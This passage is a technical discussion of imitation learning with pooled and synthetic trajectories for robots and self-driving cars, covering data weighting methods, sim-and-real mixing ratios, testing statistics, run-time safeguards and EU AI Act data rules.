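Suppose a task has S possible states and T steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The developer pools N_E expert trajectories with trajectories from another operator, for a total of N. Let η = N_E / N be the expert share, and let V_E and V_O be the total rewards that the expert and the other operator earn on average. Up to constant factors, the imitation gap from cloning the expert data alone is at most

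S T² / N_E

and the gap from cloning the pool is at most

(1 − η)(V_E − V_O) + S T² log N / N

The terms with T² reflect compounding error and shrink as data accumulate, but the term (1 − η)(V_E − V_O) does not depend on the size of the pool. If a fifth of the trajectories are the expert's (η = 0.2), and the expert earns 95 and the other operator 70, this term is 0.8 × 25 = 20.

With unlimited data, the cloned policy takes each action as often as it occurs in the pool. It then visits the same states as those in the pool and earns the pool's average reward, 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75, which is 20 less than the expert earns. Adding more of the other operator's data lowers η and therefore the reward, which would be about 70 at η = 0.01.

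Pooling can still be better when expert data are scarce. Let b be the bound for expert data alone. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound for the pool is (1 − η)(V_E − V_O) + ηb. This is smaller than b whenever V_E − V_O is, so pooling tends to help if the other operator performs better than a policy cloned from the expert data alone. With η = 0.2 and V_E − V_O = 25, pooling reduces a bound of 40 to 28 but increases a bound of 10 to 22.

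Li and colleagues also construct a task in which the lasting term is unavoidable. The system stays in its starting state whatever the controller does, and only one action earns a reward. The expert always takes that action and the other operator never does. If the expert supplies 20 per cent of the data, the cloned policy takes the right action 20 per cent of the time, so over 100 steps it earns about 20, while the expert earns 100.

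The gap V_E − V_O is small when the two sources are close, because it is at most T times the largest total variation distance between their state-action distributions at any step. If the distance never exceeds 0.01 in a 100-step task, the operators' rewards differ by at most 1.

These results assume that each source of data was produced by some policy running in the same system, which is often untrue of synthetic data. For example, the earlier dataset that left out a driver's emergency stops had a total variation distance of only 0.01 from the expert's data. But no policy would produce such recordings, since one that never braked would sometimes crash. The bound doesn't apply, so the small distance gives no assurance about a policy trained on them. The assumption also fails for frames in which a developer has placed the car half a metre off centre, even if every label is correct.

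### Weighting by resemblance to the expert

Li and colleagues weight each state-action pair by its density ratio, which is the pair's probability in the expert data divided by its probability in the pool. Estimating the two probabilities separately is hard when observations have many components, so they train a classifier to estimate the ratio, using the same approach as the two-sample test described earlier.

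The classifier's output c(s, a) lies between 0 and 1. Training labels the expert data 1 and the whole pool 0, so each expert example appears once with each label. If p_E and p_U are the frequencies in the expert data and the pool, the best possible classifier outputs

c(s, a) = p_E(s, a) / (p_E(s, a) + p_U(s, a))

The weight is then

w(s, a) = c / (1 − c) = p_E(s, a) / p_U(s, a)

A pair that makes up 2 per cent of the expert data and 1 per cent of the pool has c = 2/3 and w = 2. The policy is trained by behaviour cloning on the pool, with each example weighted by w and those with weights below a threshold δ left out. Since p_U · w = p_E, the weighted pool has the same distribution as the expert data. The pool also contains the expert data, so no weight can exceed 1/η, and a few examples can't dominate training unless the expert share η is very small.

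This calculation assumes unlimited data. With a finite dataset, a classifier that treats every pair separately fails, because it has no positive example of an expert-like pair that occurs only in the added data and so outputs 0 for it. Li and colleagues prove that with such a classifier and no threshold, the method gives the same policy as cloning the expert data alone. A neural network that memorises its training examples could fail in the same way. The method helps only if the classifier can detect that an added example resembles the expert's.

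If the classifier can separate expert-like from other examples, the bound on the imitation gap becomes

S T² / (N_E + N_S / μ)

up to constants, where N_S is the number of added trajectories. The number μ is the largest ratio between how often the expert and the other operator reach a state and take the expert's action there. With 10 expert trajectories, 1,000 added ones and μ = 20, the method has the same guarantee as 60 expert trajectories. But μ is a maximum, so the situation that the added data cover worst determines the guarantee. If the other operator makes the expert's emergency stop a thousandth as often as the expert does, μ is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is no better than for 11 expert trajectories.

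The theorem also requires a suitable threshold and suitable features for the classifier, but doesn't provide a way to find either. Li and colleagues set δ to 0 in their experiments and relied on neural networks to learn the features.

### Comparison with DemoDICE and DWBC

Li and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones on four simulated walking and running robots and five Atari video games. The "replay" data came from another agent's training history, and the "noisy" data contained some wrong action labels. In the robot tests, the noisy data consisted of 10 clean expert trajectories and 5 with random action labels. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

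| Method | Robots, replay | Robots, noisy | Games, replay | Games, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data only | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Pool, equal weights | 92 | 35 | 50 | 27 |
| Pool, density-ratio weights | 94 | 69 | 50 | 36 |
| DemoDICE | 94 | 49 | 48 | 31 |
| DWBC | 44 | 62 | 7 | 16 |

The density-ratio weights made little difference when the added data were close to the expert's, as the theory suggests. With noisy labels, they helped a lot on the robots but gave only 4 points more than expert data alone in the games. Results also varied between robots in ways the averages don't show. On the one-legged robot with noisy labels, DWBC scored 3,317, compared with 2,624 for the density-ratio weights.

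DemoDICE also weights the pool, but it first computes a target distribution d that minimises

KL(d‖p_E) + α KL(d‖p_U)

among the distributions that some policy could produce. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over d of the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. The second term keeps the target close to the pool. Li and colleagues object that the target then differs from the expert's distribution, even with unlimited data. If any distribution were allowed, DemoDICE's weight would be proportional to the density ratio raised to the power 1 / (1 + α). With α = 1, that is the square root, so a wrong action with a density ratio of 0.01 would get a relative weight of 0.1.

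DWBC trains its classifier and policy together. The classifier also takes as input the probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded action, so its output does not necessarily correspond to a density ratio. Li and colleagues developed a rival method, so their results for the other two methods need independent confirmation.

### What density ratios do to rare states

The density ratio is the product of two factors:

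w(s, a) = [p_E(s) / p_U(s)] × [p_E(a | s) / p_U(a | s)]

The action factor measures action fidelity. The state factor reduces the weight of any situation that the developers made more common than it was in the expert data. The method therefore removes wrong actions but also undoes the extra state coverage that the added data was meant to provide.

In the earlier kerb example, 10 per cent of 100,000 frames are synthetic, and near the kerb there are 50 expert frames and 950 synthetic ones. If the synthetic frames show the car steering back too sharply, the ideal weights are 0 for the synthetic frames and 1.11 for the expert ones, so the filter works well. If the synthetic frames show exactly what the driver would have done, each of the 1,000 frames gets a weight of 0.056. Their total weight is 56, the same as for the 50 expert frames in the first case, so the policy has more examples to learn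 from, but driving near the kerb counts no more in training. Deleting every frame with a weight below 0.1 would remove all 1,000, including the 50 expert frames.

If the driver never went near the kerb, every frame there gets a weight of 0, whether its action is right or wrong. This follows from Li and colleagues' theory, in which an added example is expert-like only if the expert could have reached that state. A weight of 0 is reasonable for data from a worse operator, and it prevents the policy from learning a tendency to drive abnormally, but with synthetic recoveries it discards the most useful examples.

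A developer could instead keep only the factor for actions and choose the state frequencies separately. This works where both sources cover the same states. In states with no expert recordings, p_E(a | s) is unknown, so the developer needs another check, such as asking the expert to label a sample of those states.

In *Expert Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*, Han and Zhang (2023) run a policy in a simulator and keep a transition if its next state resembles one of the expert's, even if its current state does not. To measure resemblance, they train one network to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network on the expert's states. A large prediction error means that a state is unlike the expert's.

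With one expert trajectory, this raised the cloned policy's score on a simulated hopping robot from 95 to 1,722, while the expert scored 3,608. On a running robot, the score rose only from −174 to 44, while the expert scored 4,391. Han and Zhang found the results unstable on some tasks, which they attribute to inaccurate estimates of resemblance that let bad examples through.

This filter can keep only the last step of a recovery from an unfamiliar state. If a car needs two seconds to return to its lane, the filter discards the earlier steps because they lead to states that are still unfamiliar. The threshold also excludes the 2 per cent of expert states with the largest errors. If emergencies make up 1 per cent of the recordings, they could all fall in that group, and the filter would then reject new transitions that lead to similar states.

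### Mixing ratios

Developers can also give each source a single weight. If r is the share of training that uses real data, the policy minimises

r · L_real + (1 − r) · L_sim

where the two losses are averages over the real and simulated datasets. With N real and M simulated trajectories, each real one then counts

(M / N) × r / (1 − r)

times as much as a simulated one. With 50 real trajectories, 2,000 simulated ones and r = 0.5, the factor is 40. ChauffeurNet's weight of one tenth for altered examples corresponds to a factor of 10.

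In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied r for a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. A person controlled the arm for the real demonstrations, and a planning program produced the simulated ones. The researchers trained diffusion policies on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, and tested each policy in 20 real attempts.

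Policies trained on 10, 50 and 150 real demonstrations alone succeeded in 2, 10 and 20 of 20 attempts, respectively. The best mixtures with simulated data raised successes to 14 with 10 real demonstrations and 19 with 50, but could not improve on the perfect result with 150. Success was sensitive to r, especially with only 10 real demonstrations, and collapsed as r approached zero. The choice of r mattered less with more simulated data.

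A score of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 75 to 99.9 per cent. It is also the best result from several mixtures tested, so it probably overstates how well that policy would do in new attempts. Even so, the improvement over 10 out of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues repeated the study with a second simulator in place of the real robot, which allowed 200 attempts per policy. Adding simulated data eventually stopped helping, and more data from the target environment raised the level at which this happened. According to their fitted curve, doubling the simulated data reduced the error in predicted actions by about 18 per cent, and doubling the target data reduced it by about 33 per cent. SimScale's regression planner got worse, rather than levelling off, once simulated data equalled real data.

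### Telling the policy where its data came from

In the same study, perfectly realistic simulated images made the policy worse. The planner's simulated world had different physics, so the right action differed between the two environments. When the images matched exactly, none of the policy's inputs distinguished the environments, and the labels conflicted. Adding an input that identified the environment restored performance. Realistic images helped when the physics also matched.

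This suggests labelling every training example with its source as an alternative to down-weighting. The policy can then learn both sets of actions, and the developer sets the label to "real" in use. The policy can follow the expert in states with real data, but has to generalise from the simulated examples in other states. Wei and colleagues found signs of this division in a policy trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. During a run on the real robot, most of its actions were closest to real examples, and the rest were closest to simulated ones.

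The division may also explain the collapse near r = 0. If real images look different from simulated ones, the real examples have no competing labels, so even a small weight on them can be enough to teach the policy what to do. At r = 0, the policy has no real examples to learn from.

Unlike the rendering defects that Goff and colleagues' policy used as a shortcut, a source label has a known value at deployment. But the label doesn't correct a wrong synthetic action in a state that the real data don't cover, because the policy has no other action to imitate there.

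### A proposed range for the ratio

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, propose a search range for r, given N real and M simulated trajectories. The lower limit is N / (N + M), which weights every trajectory equally. When M is more than five times N, the upper limit is about √(N / M), which weights each real trajectory roughly √(M / N) times as much as a simulated one. For their 50 real and 3,000 simulated trajectories, the range is 0.016 to 0.13.

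The upper limit comes from a simplified calculation and a judgement that real data should count more without making the simulated data irrelevant. In the researchers' simulated tests, the best results came with r between 0.016 and 0.3, so the formula was somewhat too strict. The researchers also recommend a higher r if the simulation differs greatly from reality, but they don't say how much higher. Three of the four successful policies that Wei and colleagues examined in detail used r = 0.75, although the formula gives upper limits of 0.14 to 0.32 for their datasets. The range is therefore a starting point for a search and may not transfer to another task.

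The real-robot results show how hard it is to choose within the range. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Task | Real data only | r = 0.016 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut | 11 | 17 | 11 | 16 |
| Putting away a mug | 8 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Hanging up a mug | 6 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

A count near 15 has a standard error of about 2.7, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Lei and colleagues got better results by adding a source label and training the network's other internal features to be similar for both sources. With the best r for each task, successes rose to 23, 22 and 18.

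A mixing ratio keeps rare examples but gives all synthetic data the same weight. A low weight that suits driving in the middle of the lane may leave the policy with too little training on recoveries near the kerb. A developer who chooses the ratio r by average success may not notice this, because a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of not occurring in 20 attempts.

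### Selection by effect on the policy

Resemblance to the expert is only an indirect sign that an example is useful. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how the policy would change if the developer removed the example. Let ℓ(z) be the training loss on example z, n the number of examples, and F some measure of the policy's performance. Removing z changes F by approximately

(1 / n) ∇F · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

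Here ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If higher F is better, a positive value means the policy would do better without the example. The developer can rank all the examples without retraining the policy for each one.

The ranking depends on F. If F is prediction accuracy on held-out expert data, a recovery from a state the expert avoided may appear useless. If F is the reward in closed-loop runs, the estimate is closer to what the developer wants, but it depends on which events occur in those runs. A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a set of 100, and the examples that teach the policy to handle it would then get little credit.

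The approximation can also fail for the examples that matter most. In the one-variable system described earlier, a single recording away from x = 0 was enough to reveal the expert's correction. A policy trained on that recording and many at x = 0 fits all of them perfectly. The loss on the single recording then has a derivative of zero, so the recording's estimated influence is zero, even though the policy might not stabilise the system without it. Developers should therefore retrain the policy without whole groups of rare examples and test how it performs.

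Mutual information is a measure of how well the state predicts the action. The contribution of a single pair is

log [p(a | s) / p(a)]

and a developer can rank trajectories by their average contribution. The score is high for actions that are unusual overall but predictable in context. If a driver makes an emergency stop in 1 per cent of frames, and the observations show clearly when, each of these frames scores log 100 ≈ 4.6, while ordinary frames score about 0.01. In principle, then, this method favours rare emergencies.

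In practice, the developer has to estimate p(a | s) from similar states. If one of the ten most similar frames also shows hard braking, the estimate is 0.1 and the score is log 10 ≈ 2.3. If none does, the estimate is 0 and the score is minus infinity. A correct emergency stop can therefore rank near the top or at the bottom, depending on whether the dataset contains another like it.

Consistent actions also raise mutual information, even when they are wrong. A program that always steers back too sharply may score higher than a person whose corrections vary, so the score doesn't measure how closely the actions match the expert's.

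### Using bad trajectories as labelled examples

A trajectory that ends in a crash is a bad example to imitate, but it can teach a policy to recognise a dangerous plan. ChauffeurNet used such trajectories with penalties. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the trajectories as inputs to a critic, a model that evaluates and corrects plans.

The driving system first produces a rough trajectory from a camera image, the car's speed and a target point. The same model, with some additional parameters, then takes this trajectory and the image as input. It checks for six kinds of risk, such as a collision or a wrong speed, and generates a written suggestion for changing the trajectory. Finally, it outputs a corrected trajectory.

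To train the critic, the researchers collected about 2 million trajectories from the system's first stage and made another 10.9 million by altering expert trajectories so that the car drove too fast or too slowly, moved into another lane, or headed for an obstacle. About 16 per cent of the altered trajectories, or 1.8 million, were deliberate collisions. A rule-based program labelled the risks, and the expert's trajectory served as the correction. Some unaltered expert trajectories taught the critic not to change good plans.

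The alterations change the plan but not the car's position in the recorded image. The expert's trajectory is therefore a genuine expert label for that scene, and the false actions never become targets. But because the car's position is unaltered, these examples don't show the critic what to do when the car is already off course.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, with three runs per version.

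| Version | Successful routes |
|---|---|
| First stage only | 70.6 ± 1.5% |
| Correction without a written critique | 71.1 ± 0.5% |
| Critic without the altered expert trajectories | 72.3 ± 0.5% |
| Critic with the altered expert trajectories | 73.3 ± 0.3% |

The critic gained 2.7 percentage points in total, or about six routes, and the altered expert trajectories account for about two of those routes. These are small effects for 10.9 million examples, though the improvement was larger on a set of 44 difficult routes, from 61.4 to 72.7 per cent. Correcting the plan a second time gained one more route, and a third correction lost two.

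This approach keeps rare dangerous trajectories that a filter based on resemblance would delete, and even makes them common. Its weakness is the program's definition of danger. The program flags a direction risk if a plan strays more than two metres from the expert's path, so the critic may learn to reject a safe pass on the right because the expert happened to pass on the left.

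## What should be shown before such a policy controls a dangerous system?

Added trajectories can improve a policy's average score while making the policy worse in an emergency. Before deployment, a developer therefore needs to know which behaviour the added data changed and how often the policy still fails.

### Isolating the effect of the added data

The developer should first compare a policy trained on expert data alone with one trained on the same data plus the synthetic trajectories. Both need the same network, the same number of training steps and equally careful tuning. If only the second policy brakes for no reason or leaves its lane, the added data probably caused it. The developer should record comfort, progress and needless braking as well as crashes, because a combined score can hide changes in these measures, as it hid the jerkier driving in SimScale.

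Another control is to train a policy only on expert frames, repeated until each type of situation is as common as in the mixed dataset. If this policy also becomes overly cautious near pedestrians, the cause is how often those situations appear. Otherwise, the synthetic actions or images are the more likely cause.

Varying the synthetic share while keeping the expert data fixed also helps identify why a policy fails. A sudden jump in failures suggests that the policy is averaging actions. In the parked-car example, a policy trained with squared error passes safely until right-hand passes exceed 10 per cent of the data, then hits the car every time. A steady rise suggests that the policy is copying unsafe labels, because a policy that samples its actions from the data fails in proportion to the share of unsafe labels.

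The test may need to include very small synthetic shares. In the kerb example, the developer would have to reduce the overall synthetic share from 10 to about 0.6 per cent to have equal numbers of synthetic and expert frames near the kerb. A test with no share below 5 per cent would not show what the policy does near the kerb when most of the frames there are from the expert.

Training also involves chance, since the network starts from random parameters and sees the examples in random order. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the results vary on the same data. If the collision rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across training runs, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 4 points. About eight runs per dataset would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, so a difference of 5 points would be unlikely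 to arise by chance.

Large variation between seeds can reveal a fault. If policies trained with different seeds agree on the expert's path but react differently to a small push, the data don't determine the correction, as with the one-variable recordings at x = 0. The developer should also test the exact policy that will control the machine, since a good average over seeds doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

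Closed-loop runs reveal compounding errors, and runs with reactive traffic reveal whether the policy has learned to exploit vehicles that follow a recording. But if the simulated drivers always brake in time, a policy that cuts in front of them looks safe. A developer can vary the drivers' reaction time, for example from half a second to two seconds. If collisions rise steeply as reactions slow, the policy depends on other drivers to prevent crashes.

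Finally, the developer should report results separately for each type of situation. Suppose emergencies make up 1 per cent of runs, and added data lower the failure rate in ordinary runs from 2 to 1 per cent but raise it in emergencies from 10 to 50 per cent. The overall failure rate still falls, from about 2.1 to 1.5 per cent, which hides the increase in emergencies. The developer should choose how to group situations before seeing the results, because some groups can appear to change by chance. With 20 groups and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, one group on average will appear to have changed even if none has.

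### How much a clean test record proves

If a policy fails with probability p in each run, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives this outcome a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on a policy's failure rate is about 1 per cent, so the runs rule out only failure rates above that. Showing with the same confidence that the policy fails less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1 to 1.6 per cent. If the developer then retrains the policy to fix that failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

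The rule is less accurate for very small samples, which provide little evidence anyway. If 300 runs include only three emergencies and the policy handles all three, it might still fail in up to 63 per cent of emergencies.

Deliberately testing the policy in emergencies takes fewer trials than testing it on ordinary drives. If the policy succeeds in 300 independent emergencies, it probably fails in no more than 1 per cent of emergencies. If one drive in 1,000 contains an emergency, such failures probably affect at most one drive in 100,000. Establishing that bound with ordinary drives would take about 300,000 of them. The calculation holds only if the frequency of emergencies is known and the tests resemble real emergencies.

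The runs must also be independent and typical of actual use. Driving the same ten routes 30 times each provides much less evidence than driving 300 different routes. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, repeating a run provides no new evidence.

### When one generator makes both training and test data

If a simulator never shows a child stepping out between parked cars, that event will be missing from the training data. Testing the policy in the same simulator will not reveal the problem, no matter how many runs the developer adds.

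Let m be the share of real situations that the generator can't produce. After n clean simulated runs, the failure rate on the road could be as high as

(1 − m) · 3/n + m

because the policy might fail in every missing situation. With 3,000 clean runs and m at 0.5 per cent, the bound is about 0.6 per cent. With 3 million clean runs, it is still 0.5 per cent. The developer usually doesn't know m and can't estimate it from the generator's own output.

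Errors in the simulator's physics cause the same problem. If it gives tyres too much grip on wet roads, a policy can learn to brake late and still stop in time in every test. Similarly, a policy trained and tested only in comma.ai's world model, which understated sideways movements, could appear to steer by the right amount.

At least one test should use a source that had no part in producing the training data, such as the conventional simulator in which Goff and colleagues tested their lane-keeping policy. On a test track, engineers can also start the car off centre and see how it recovers. If the test uses real recordings, the developer should withhold them from both the generator and the policy, since a generator trained on the test drives could reproduce them in the policy's training data.

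Different simulators can share a fault, such as an inaccurate tyre model or overly polite simulated drivers. A second simulator is most useful if the developer knows how its assumptions differ from the first one's.

### Enforcing limits at run time

A safeguard can check each action before the machine executes it. The simplest kind cuts off any command beyond a fixed limit, such as a maximum joint angle. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the policy and also uses it during training.

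Their method applies to flow-matching policies, which start with random actions and turn them into a plan in a fixed number of steps. Let x be the current version of the plan and d the next step that the network proposes. Each limit has the form a · x ≤ b. ActSafeGuard finds how much of the step fits within the limits:

α = min (b − a · x) / (a · d)

taking the minimum over the limits that the step moves towards. If α is less than 1, it multiplies the whole step by α. For example, if a joint is at 0.8, its limit is 1.0 and the step would add 0.5, then α is 0.4 and the joint stops exactly at 1.0. If the same step would have moved another joint by 0.3, it now moves it by 0.12. The plan stays within the limits at every step if it starts within them.

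The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-armed robot with 12 arm joints. They set the limits to the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations, so every demonstration was within them. Two existing robot models trained on these demonstrations without a safeguard still often broke the position limits. The model π0.5 stayed within all of them in only 51 per cent of the steps it executed, and Fast-WAM in 23 per cent.

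However, many of these violations may have been harmless. A joint that rests at its lowest recorded position crosses the limit with the slightest error, and one such joint makes the whole step count as unsafe. If each of 12 joints independently stayed within its limits 95 per cent of the time, all 12 would do so only 54 per cent of the time.

With the safeguard, both models stayed within the limits at every step. The table shows the effect on π0.5 under position limits. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy between the policy's planned actions and those in the demonstrations, in thousandths, so lower values are closer to the expert. "Clipped" means the program cut off values beyond the limits after the policy had planned its actions.

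| Task | Distance: no limits | Clipped | ActSafeGuard | Success: no limits | Clipped | ActSafeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a pot | 11.88 | 11.84 | 6.27 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Placing a shoe | 1.05 | 1.15 | 3.48 | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Hanging a mug | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.49 | 21% | 27% | 34% |
| Placing a cup | 13.04 | 13.05 | 9.60 | 90% | 92% | 97% |

ActSafeGuard brought the policy's actions closer to the expert's on two tasks and moved them further away on the other two. Clipping barely changed the distances. Ma and colleagues conclude that their method preserves the policy's original actions better than correcting them afterwards, but these results support that only for the pot and the cup. On the mug task, the actions moved slightly further from the expert's and the policy succeeded more often, so distance again did not predict performance. Each success rate comes from 100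 attempts, and Ma and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

Training has to account for how the safeguard alters each step. In one test, the researchers kept the safeguard during training but prevented the network from learning how its output affected α. With position and speed limits, the success rate for placing the shoe fell from 98 to 3 per cent, although every step stayed within the limits.

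Limiting a policy's actions doesn't ensure that it takes the right one. With ActSafeGuard, π0.5 never broke a position limit but still failed to hang the mug in 66 of 100 attempts. A limit on how fast a car may turn its wheels doesn't make it brake for a pedestrian.

Limits taken from training data also reflect the data's faults. If an expert never braked harder than 4 m/s², a limit based on those recordings would prevent an emergency stop at 8 m/s². An impossible trajectory makes the limit too loose. Ma and colleagues set their speed limits from 300 simulator-generated demonstrations per task. For placing a shoe, the limit for one joint was 3.98 radians per control step, more than half a turn, compared with at most 0.15 for the same joint in the other three tasks. A limit that high restricts almost nothing, and a sudden jump in one of the generated demonstrations may have caused it.

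### Policies that depend on their safeguard

A policy can come to depend on a safeguard that was active while the expert demonstrated the task. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) asked 20 people to fly a simulated lunar lander. Near an obstacle, a safety program took over the controls. Elsewhere, it blocked any command that opposed its own. The program had no information about where the person wanted to go.

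With this help, people completed 96 per cent of their flights safely, compared with 38.5 per cent without it. In the environment without obstacles, successful assisted flights also took longer, averaging 27 seconds instead of 15.5, and ended with the lander much closer to upright. A policy trained on assisted flights therefore learns to fly more slowly and steadily than the same people do unaided.

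In the hardest environment, the lander had to pass through a narrow gap. A person and a safety program had flown the demonstrations together. A policy cloned from these assisted flights could not avoid the obstacles by itself but succeeded when the safety program was also active, so it had replaced only the person.

A developer should test the policy both with and without its safeguard, and count how often the safeguard intervenes. If adding data raises interventions from 1 to 5 per 100 drives, the policy has become worse even if the number of crashes stays the same. Each intervention also relies on the safeguard's sensors and model being right at that moment.

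### A certificate for the whole controller

Some methods from control theory give a mathematical bound on how far a machine can stray. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) combine two controllers in layers. The upper one is a learned policy, trained to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the state, which helps it correct small deviations as the expert would. The lower one corrects for differences between the machine's predicted and measured motion.

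Let x*(t) be the state under the expert in the known model of the machine, and X(t) the state of the real machine under both controllers. The researchers bound the average distance between the two at every moment:

E ‖X(t) − x*(t)‖ ≤ ρ_policy + ρ_uncertainty

The first term covers imitation errors and shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n for n demonstrations. The second covers model errors, random disturbances and a different range of starting states, and it does not shrink with more demonstrations.

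The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The developer knows limits on how strong the unmodelled forces and random disturbances can be in each state.
- The modelled machine is incrementally stable under the expert, with a known minimum rate at which any two runs converge.
- The expert and the learned policy both respond smoothly to changes in the state, again within known limits.
- The learned model of the machine is accurate on the demonstrations.

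These conditions suit keeping an aircraft on course better than driving in traffic, where the driver may suddenly switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

The bound also measures distance from the training trajectories, as Gahlawat and colleagues state. If those trajectories misrepresent the expert, the certificate guarantees that the machine will follow the misrepresentation closely. Suppose synthetic trajectories cut a corner by half a metre, and the certificate guarantees that the car will stay within 0.2 m of them on average. The car will then cut the corner by at least 0.3 m on average, and the certificate will still be valid.

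The researchers tested the method only in a small simulation with four state variables and 20 demonstrations. With model errors and disturbances, the learned policy was unstable on its own, but adding the lower controller kept the machine near the expert's path. This supports the design, but a machine that has to interpret camera images would be a much harder test.

### What the rules ask of training data

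*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission text, including the July 2026 amendments) requires the training, validation and testing data for "high-risk" AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must examine where the data came from, how they prepared and labelled them, what they assume the data represent, and what is missing. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate.

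The article doesn't mention synthetic data or set a numerical threshold for how closely one dataset must match another. It does allow a combination of datasets to meet the requirements, so synthetic recoveries could fill a gap in expert recordings even though neither dataset would be representative alone. A wrong synthetic action is arguably an error in the data, but the article gives no method for finding one in a state the expert never visited.

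Article 10 also doesn't apply directly to most of the machines discussed so far. The Act's annex lists product laws in two sections, and only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 10, apply to high-risk systems in products under Section B, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Section B includes motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft. As Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains, the July amendments also moved machinery there. This change affects many industrial robots. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for such AI systems to the separate rules on machinery.

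The article will still cover some safety-critical controllers, but later than planned. It will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to Cooley. For high-risk systems in products under Section A, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance.

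ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance on machine learning in aviation, but neither is a law in itself.

A universal threshold for the fidelity of synthetic data would be hard to set, because the measured distance between synthetic and real data depends heavily on the measure used. A developer could instead set a threshold for one machine and one type of situation, such as the largest braking error that still lets a car stop before a pedestrian. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 6.25 m, and one that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 7.1 m. If the expert would have stopped half a metre short of the pedestrian, an error of 1 m/s² is too large.
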